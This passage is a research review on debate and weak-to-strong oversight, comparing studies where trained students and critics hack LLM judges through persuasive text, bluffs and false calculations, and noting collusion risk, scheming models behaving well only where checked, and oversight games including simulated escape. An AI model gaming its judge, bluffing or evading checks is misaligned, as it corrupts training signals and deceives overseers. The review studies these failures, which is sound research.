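Without a critic, the student's accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The student learned to write text that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and the student's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

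| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) | PGR from the unassisted student (%) | PGR from the judge's own score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6 | 0 | 56 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 | 45 | 76 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 | 100 | 100 |

The published figure of 45% comes from the gap that remains after training with the unassisted judge:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45$$

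The last column uses the judge's own 66.7% as the baseline instead, so the student with a critic recovers 8.0 of 10.6 points, or 76%. That nearly equals Lang and colleagues' figure for science questions, but the match is a coincidence. Their supervisor and student had the same task of judging proposed answers, whereas 66.7% is the judge's score at solving the problems and doesn't measure its skill at judging solutions.

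Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they could reach the baseline's 72.6% only by luck.

The two-point difference is also less certain than it looks. The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference. If the answers carried only as much information as a quarter as many independent ones, the standard error would double to 1.4 points, and the difference would be only 1.5 standard errors. The ceiling comes from a single training run. The ceiling's 95% interval alone would allow a PGR from about 35% to 65%.

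Some of the delay in hacking could also reflect slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they don't test this explanation. But slower learning can't easily explain why, with a weakened judge, a second multi-player format held up better than the first.

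Judge hacking also seems to generalise more easily than mathematical skill. The student's training score rose well above its validation score when it was rewarded for correct answers, but this gap was much smaller when a judge gave the rewards. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size sped up hacking and hurt validation performance most for the student rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weak points may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could do widespread damage.

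### A rebuttal helps when the judge is very weak

Letting the proposer answer the critique helped only when the team restricted the judge's reasoning. With this rebuttal, student accuracy under the restricted judge was nearly as high as under the normal judge with only a critique.

The judge's MCC fell at about the same rate in these two cases, although the weakened judge started lower. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. A student can still learn from a noisy judge, though more slowly, as long as the judge's verdicts favour correct answers on average.

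Adding a rebuttal improved the judge's verdicts, but the transcripts show that it did not make the debate more honest. Without a rebuttal, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, and the weakened judge often believed them. With one, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the proposer also became more aggressive towards the critic.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when a judge labels a fixed set of answers, which is compatible with DeepMind's finding. Elasky and colleagues' critic could win by agreeing with a correct answer, so it had little reason to bluff and there was less for a rebuttal to correct. DeepMind's critic gained from every vote against the proposer and could learn throughout training which bluffs worked.

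### Telling the players to mislead

In another test, the team instructed the proposer to give a convincing but wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic. Debate again kept the judge more reliable. In a separate test with the weakened judge, the team instructed the critic to bring about the wrong verdict. The judge performed worse, but the student's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate.

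This is probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than inventing a convincing wrong solution. The reward did not depend on obeying the instruction, so the model learned to ignore it. Training also led models to ignore good instructions. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, whichever prompt it had.

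Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that the model acquired in earlier training and has reason to protect. In their companion post, they add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that models which are already misaligned could collude. They plan to begin debate training before models reach that point.

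### The critic can hack the judge too

All of these results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the student's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players. With limits of up to 150 words the game stayed balanced, but a critique that short may not have room to explain a subtle error.

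They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which judge hacking got worse during debate training. That work trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The proposer's accuracy rose further with a critic than without one, but stayed below the level reached with rewards for correct answers. The critic learned to condemn nearly everything in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This problem was worst when the critic had a second turn. The published curves come from a single random seed.

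A student can improve while its judge deteriorates because a critic pushes the judge in the opposite direction from an unassisted student. The unassisted student learns to get wrong answers accepted, while the critic learns to get correct ones rejected, which harms training less. If the critic's pressure leaves the judge accepting 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, correct answers still receive four times as much reward on average. The signal disappears only when the judge rejects everything, which is close to what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

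Several differences could explain why one team reports less hacking and the other more:

- **Length limits.** This has the best support, because DeepMind's own critic hacked the judge when the limit was absent.
- **The judge.** Wells and colleagues saw slower hacking with a stronger judge, and DeepMind's critic bluffed more against the weakened one.
- **Room to improve.** Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its easier problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. A critic that meets few real errors can win only by inventing them. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.
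- **The comparison.** Kenton and colleagues ask whether a critic slows the judge's decline relative to having no critic. Wells and colleagues emphasise that the judge declines at all. Both can be true of the same training run.

The critic also had the advantage of speaking last in DeepMind's main experiment, so the two studies don't differ in this respect. Carro and colleagues, who review both studies, call debate training promising but still consider preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

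One remedy is to reward the critic for helping the judge reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using correct answers and a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. So it could recognise errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or its verdicts were hard to change. In related work, *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics rewarded only for how another model revised its answer didn't become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In any case, a developer with enough correct answers to train the critic this way could use them to reward the student directly.

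Another possibility is to have the debaters cooperate instead of compete. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that competing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones, and that a little noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. The second result is a reason for caution about any weak judge. The first has little experimental support so far. DeepMind's preliminary runs that allowed debaters to draw did no better than the baseline, although allowing draws is much weaker than full cooperation.

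### Selection as a cheap stand-in for training

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used *best-of-N* selection to study these dynamics without training anything. This method samples N answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Like training, it favours whatever the judge scores highly, and a larger N does so more strongly.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open-weight judge scored every combination. The team could then calculate what would happen with more or less selection on each side. If an answer is ranked $r$ from the bottom in a pool of $N$, the chance that the best of $n$ random draws is that answer is

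$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The judge's favourite among 50 solutions therefore has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The ranking is reversed for the critic, so selection favours the critiques that count most against the solution. The procedure cost about $500 per question, and the main experiment covered only 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language.

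Selecting solutions with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where selection hacked the judge even without any training. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming and Lean problems. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs. On Lean, letting the proposer reason for longer worked better than a debate of the same length.

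On average, an ordinary prompted critic provided nearly all of the benefit, and selecting the critic's most damaging critiques added almost nothing. Stronger selection did help on programming problems where the critic could only just find an input that broke the program.

One of these critiques shows that a judge can appear stronger because it believed a false calculation. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer's formula gives 6 steps for a centre with two neighbours. In the winning critique, the critic claims that the right answer is 4. The judge's confidence in the solution is 59% after a weaker critique and zero after this one. Both numbers of steps are wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour takes three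 more steps on average. The student would benefit from the judge's correct verdict, but training would also reward the critique and teach the critic that a confidently stated number is enough to win, even if it is wrong.

A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post reports that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking out the harshest one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This resembles Lang and colleagues' result, where most of the gain appeared only after averaging over four separate sets of debates. A developer with spare computing power might do better to sample several critiques for each answer than to train a harsher critic.

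### Why did frozen critics fail in training?

Elasky and colleagues improved labels with a frozen critic, and Arcadia Alignment got nearly the full benefit of debate from one. These findings are hard to reconcile with a sentence in DeepMind's paper, where Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics in preliminary runs did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential.

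The most natural explanation is that a frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to one larger frozen judge, which starts out more accurate but still misses errors that optimisation can find. Best-of-N selection applies too little pressure to reveal this, because it only chooses among answers the model already writes and can't carry a trick from one question to the next. The Arcadia team lists this as a limitation. If judge hacking spreads across questions as easily as DeepMind's results suggest, this is a serious gap in the method.

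A model trained against a frozen evaluator can score higher while getting worse at its task. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a model trained against a frozen network that predicted whether its answers would succeed. Between updates 250 and 1,500, the predicted score rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero. A better frozen network didn't help, but continually retraining the network on the model's latest answers did. The comparison with debate is loose because that model could follow the network's gradients directly, whereas a debater only sees votes and so should find a judge's weaknesses more slowly. *RLAC* (2025) also updates its critic during training, alongside the generator, so that the critic keeps up with the generator's current weaknesses, and it leaves the verdict to an outside validator.

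Alternatively, DeepMind's frozen critics may just have been weak. At labelling time, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The student began training slightly below the judge's level, so a frozen critic of similar ability would have helped little. A critic that trains with the student can gain that advantage over time. The paper gives no scores for the frozen critics and describes the runs as preliminary, so there is little evidence for the word "essential".

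The team's measurements are consistent with either explanation. When they matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, the critic clearly improved only during the first quarter of the run, and the proposer only during roughly the first 40%. The student's accuracy then held steady while the critic was no longer visibly improving. The critic may still have been adapting to each new trick without becoming stronger overall, or it may already have been good enough.

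Freezing the trained critic at that point and continuing to train the proposer would distinguish the two. If accuracy then collapsed, the critic would have to keep adapting throughout the student's training. If accuracy held, developers could train a good critic once and reuse it, which would take less compute and make it easier to check the critic for bluffing before it influenced any rewards.

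## Does the help carry over to harder items?

Help is most valuable on items that the supervisor couldn't judge alone, but neither of the two debate pipelines tested whether it reaches such items. Sang and colleagues and Lang and colleagues both split their questions at random, so each student's test was about as hard as its training data. There are two ways the help might carry over:

- **Through the supervisor.** It learns to use debates or critiques on easy items with correct labels, then labels hard items with the same kind of help.
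- **Through the student.** It trains on assisted labels for easy items, then has to answer hard ones.

No published experiment seems to have tested either, because none varies both the help the supervisor gets and the difficulty of the items. The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary difficulty but give the supervisor no help.

### Early results on easy training data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained or prompted open models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic. The team sorted them by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They then calculated the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR), using scores on hard test questions only:

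$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Unlike PGR, this starts from the strong model's own untrained score, so it doesn't depend on how good the supervisor is.

Easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, often with only ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples are enough to draw out knowledge the model already has, much as Burns and colleagues argued for weak labels. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

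Another of their experiments gives a rough target for assistance. They added errors to the labels, at twice the rate on hard questions as on easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard tests than training on the hard ones. If a supervisor mislabels 10% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, help that cuts the second figure to 20% would remove a third of the errors on hard items, but training on unassisted easy labels might still work better. If the remaining errors followed a pattern that the student could learn, the help would have to be better still.

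In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the supervisor's side of the problem. They reasoned that evaluating a solution is easier than writing one, so an evaluator might transfer to hard problems better than a solver. They trained both on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The evaluator learned to judge each step of a solution. It then scored solutions to problems from all five levels, and these scores helped train the solver.

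The table shows how many test problems a 7-billion-parameter solver got right after different kinds of training. Sun and colleagues used two collections of worked solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath. Their percentages imply 238 easy and 262 hard test problems.

| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked solutions to easy problems | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
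| Then rewards for correct answers to easy problems | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| Then rewards on all problems, with the evaluator | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |

The best MetaMath solver scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, though Sun and colleagues present the score as progress beyond human supervision. With the evaluator's help, the PRM800K solver got 48 more problems right than it did after training on the worked solutions alone, and 41 of them were easy. For MetaMath, 23 of the 26 extra problems were easy.

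They also tried iterative DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions. The MetaMath solver got 42 hard problems right when trained on easy problems only, but 28 when they added hard problems, on which the evaluator was the only source of rewards. The drop may mean that the evaluator's verdicts on hard solutions were unreliable, although a single unstable training run could also explain it.

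The evaluator did better when it only had to choose among finished solutions. In a programming test, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with its single most likely program. The solve rate was 10.7% when an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs. So a supervisor trained on easy items can be useful on harder ones, but Sun and colleagues got much less encouraging results from training a student against it.

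Burns and colleagues had already found a less favourable result with chess puzzles, where models trained on easy puzzles got better at easy ones but underperformed on hard ones. They cautioned that puzzle ratings reflect what people find hard, which may differ from what models find hard.

### Later tests

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took up this problem in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models to questions in six datasets. Their method, borrowed from educational testing, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and chooses the values that best fit the answers:

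$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, finetuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Finetuning helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the model did worse than it had before finetuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model finetuned on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups but poorly on the harder half.

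Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human ideas of difficulty, which hardly correlated with what models got wrong. If so, many of the "hard" test questions in those studies were easy for the models. This can't be the whole explanation, since one of Hase and colleagues' seven measures was based on how hard weaker models found each question, and easy training worked well on that measure too. Kordi and colleagues also finetuned models that had already learned to follow instructions, and some of their difficulty groups had only about a hundred questions, so there may have been little to gain at any level of difficulty. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one group made almost no difference to performance on any other.

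The training method also seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on problems about networks of points and links. Training on small networks improved results on larger ones with every method except plain supervised finetuning, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO transferred best. Accuracy still fell as the networks grew.

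*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested on-policy distillation from a teacher model. Training on grade-school arithmetic and training on very hard mathematics both helped substantially, with final average scores within two points of each other. Both generally did worse than training on a mixture of difficulties. The teacher wasn't a weak supervisor, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of bad labels. It suggests, though, that a developer with a good training signal on easy items may not need many hard ones.

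Help has the least to correct on easy items. If a supervisor is already right on 95% of them, even perfect help can change only 5% of the labels. A student that learns from easy items could therefore do well on hard ones while gaining almost nothing from the assistance. But if the supervisor makes a systematic error on easy items, such as a misconception that also affects hard questions, correcting it might help the student a great deal.

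### When the supervisor is out of its depth

Other studies keep the difficulty of the items roughly fixed and make the supervisor less suited to judging them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how often a weaker model succeeds in overseeing a stronger one in four games. It gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill in each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

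$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The study then relates these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on a public leaderboard. At a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. All four rates fall further against stronger opponents.

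At this gap, the estimate gives debate almost no advantage over guessing, even though its figure is far higher than the rest, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. The figures are extrapolated from fitted lines and assume the best number of intermediate overseers between the weak model and the strong one. The ratings themselves are more encouraging, since on most of the datasets more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

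A stronger debater widens the capability gap without changing the judge's own ability, but a harder question makes the task harder for both of them. On a hard question, the critic may understand little more than the judge does.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the problem of hard items. The original weak-to-strong set-up draws all its data from the same source, but Jeon and colleagues trained the supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another. They define the size of the shift by how much worse the supervisor does on the new data, so a set of harder items would count as a shift.

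Their first test used photographs with 19 kinds of corruption that the supervisor had not trained on. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. A student may therefore fail to overcome its supervisor's errors precisely when the items are unfamiliar to the supervisor.

Jeon and colleagues address this by using several weak supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student starts with items on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights as it trains on the rest. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, without seeing any ground-truth labels, and the method beat the alternatives on images, text and preferences. Starting with items on which supervisors agree would be riskier if the supervisors were assisted, because they may agree only because they read the same argument.

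### Keeping only the labels worth trusting

A developer could also keep the weak labels that are probably right and discard the others. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this in *Trust Functions*. A small network takes the weak model's internal activations as it finishes an answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They train this network on a dataset with known answers, then use it to score the weak labels on a dataset without known answers. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

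In mathematics, the network was trained on MATH and scored the weak model's answers to OMNI-MATH, a harder set of olympiad problems. The students were then tested on AIME competition problems, of which the 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor solved only about 4%.

| Training | AIME accuracy, 4B student (%) | AIME accuracy, 8B student (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 19.6 | 26.0 |
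| Weak labels the network trusted | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| Correct labels | 22.9 | 27.4 |

The trusted labels recovered about 92% of the benefit of correct labels for the smaller student and 91% for the larger, compared with 72.5% and 83.5% for randomly chosen labels. The filter added 2.4 points for one student and 0.6 for the other. About 31% of the labels it kept were wrong.

The filter favours easier items, so its success is partly another example of easy training data improving results on hard tests. To check how much of the benefit comes from the easier items, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on randomly chosen chess puzzles with the same mix of difficulties as the filtered ones. The easier mix helped the 1.7B and 4B students. The 8B and 14B students did slightly worse with it than with an ordinary random sample, although they gained 4 and 6 points from the filter. The larger students'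 gains must therefore come from more than the easier mix.

A strict filter may leave few hard items to learn from. A threshold meant to keep errors below 10% retained only 16.1% of the labels. The network also worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Nobody seems to have tried such a filter on assisted labels. Assistance might complement the filter by making more of the hard labels good enough to keep. But a filter trained on easy items, where fluent arguments are usually right, might keep hard labels backed by fluent arguments even when those arguments are wrong.

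### Why help could grow or shrink with difficulty

As items get harder, the judge and the critic both make more mistakes, so the benefit of a critique depends on how far the critic stays ahead. Suppose the judge follows the critic's verdict on a share $u$ of the items, chosen at random, and its own on the rest. Then

$$\text{gain in label accuracy} = u \times (\text{critic's accuracy} - \text{judge's accuracy})$$

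The numbers in this table are invented to show what could happen.

| Items | Judge alone (%) | Critic (%) | Gap (points) | Share $u$ | Judge with help (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 94 | 98 | 4 | 0.75 | 97 | 3 |
| Moderate | 80 | 96 | 16 | 0.75 | 92 | 12 |
| Hard | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0.50 | 70 | 10 |
| Hardest | 50 | 54 | 4 | 0.25 | 51 | 1 |

The judge hardly needs the critic on easy items. Critiques help most on items of moderate difficulty, where the judge starts to make mistakes but the critic is still reliable. The gap in ability between them is widest on hard items, but there the judge can't follow some of the critic's explanations and ignores them. On the hardest items, neither can work out the answer.

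If help increases from easy to moderate items but decreases from hard to hardest ones, a researcher who tests only one of these ranges would draw the wrong conclusion about the overall trend. The gain could also turn negative if the critic became confidently wrong on items the judge would have got right.

We can't tell from the existing experiments where the peak lies. Elasky and colleagues found two of their three large gains on the harder task, ARC-AGI-2, but they used different models for each task, so they couldn't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of model capability. Extra debate turns helped DeepMind's weakened judge, but the problems in that experiment didn't get harder.

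A supervisor that learned to use help on easy items may have found that the critic is right 98% of the time and that checking is a waste of effort. If the critic is wrong on a fifth of hard items and the supervisor follows it there without checking, the labels might still improve on average, but they would include all of the critic's mistakes.

### Training on hard items that people can check

Ansh Radhakrishnan suggests avoiding much of this problem by choosing different training data. He argues that the fields where people can check an AI's work aren't always easier than those where they can't. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, and people may have made more progress on it only because they have worked on it longer. A developer could therefore train a model on difficult cryptography with reliable supervision and hope that it generalizes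 to safety research. The model would have to transfer what it learned to a new domain, but not to harder problems.

To evaluate assisted supervision, researchers could test debates and critiques on hard problems with known answers, using the same models they plan to deploy. They wouldn't have to guess from easy items whether the critic still knows more than the judge.

However, a change of domain may be at least as hard for a model as a change of difficulty. In the experiments on networks, models had more trouble when the same kind of problem appeared in a different form, such as code or ordinary language, than when it got harder in the same form. The trust filter also worked on harder mathematics but did worse when the task format changed. Neither experiment tested anything like the step from cryptography to safety research. There is also some evidence that help can carry over between domains,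 since critiques of mathematics mistakes helped a model with science questions in the CritICL experiment.

Radhakrishnan also acknowledges that a scheming model could probably tell the checkable domains from the others, behave well where people can check and cause problems elsewhere. He expects the plan to work better between related technical fields than from cryptography to, say, population ethics. He thinks developers will eventually need models to generalize to harder work as well, though perhaps only after AI has helped with much of the safety research.

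### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would train students on each combination of two kinds of label and two kinds of training item, then score every student on hard items. Programming or mathematics problems would suit this test because the experimenter can hide the correct answers from the supervisor and still use them for scoring.

1. Rank the problems by how often a range of models outside the experiment get them wrong. Set aside an easy group and a hard group.
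2. Train two copies of a weak supervisor on correct labels for easy problems only. Give one copy critiques or debates to read and the other none.
3. Have each copy label fresh easy and hard problems under the same conditions, and measure how accurate the labels are.
4. Train four copies of the student on equal numbers of labels: unassisted easy, assisted easy, unassisted hard and assisted hard.
5. Test all four on new hard problems, along with an untrained student and a strong ceiling trained on correct labels for hard problems.

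The unassisted supervisor should get as much computing power as the assisted supervisor and its critic use together. It could use this to vote several times on each item or to average several copies of itself. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of extra computation.

The third step shows whether the help carries over through the supervisor, by comparing how well the two copies label hard items after learning from easy ones. Comparing the two students trained on labels for easy items shows whether the help carries over through the student. The student trained on assisted labels for hard items should also beat both of those students. If it doesn't, a developer could skip the labels for hard items and train on those for easy items, however much the critiques improved the supervisor's verdicts.

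The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the students score around 70% and we want to know whether help adds 4 points more with hard training items than with easy ones. If the four students' errors were independent, we would need about 2,100 test problems for that difference to be two standard errors from zero. Using the same problems for all four should reduce the number, but each student would need several training runs to account for random variation. A group of moderate items would also be worth adding, because if help is most useful there, comparing only easy and very hard items could make it look useless.
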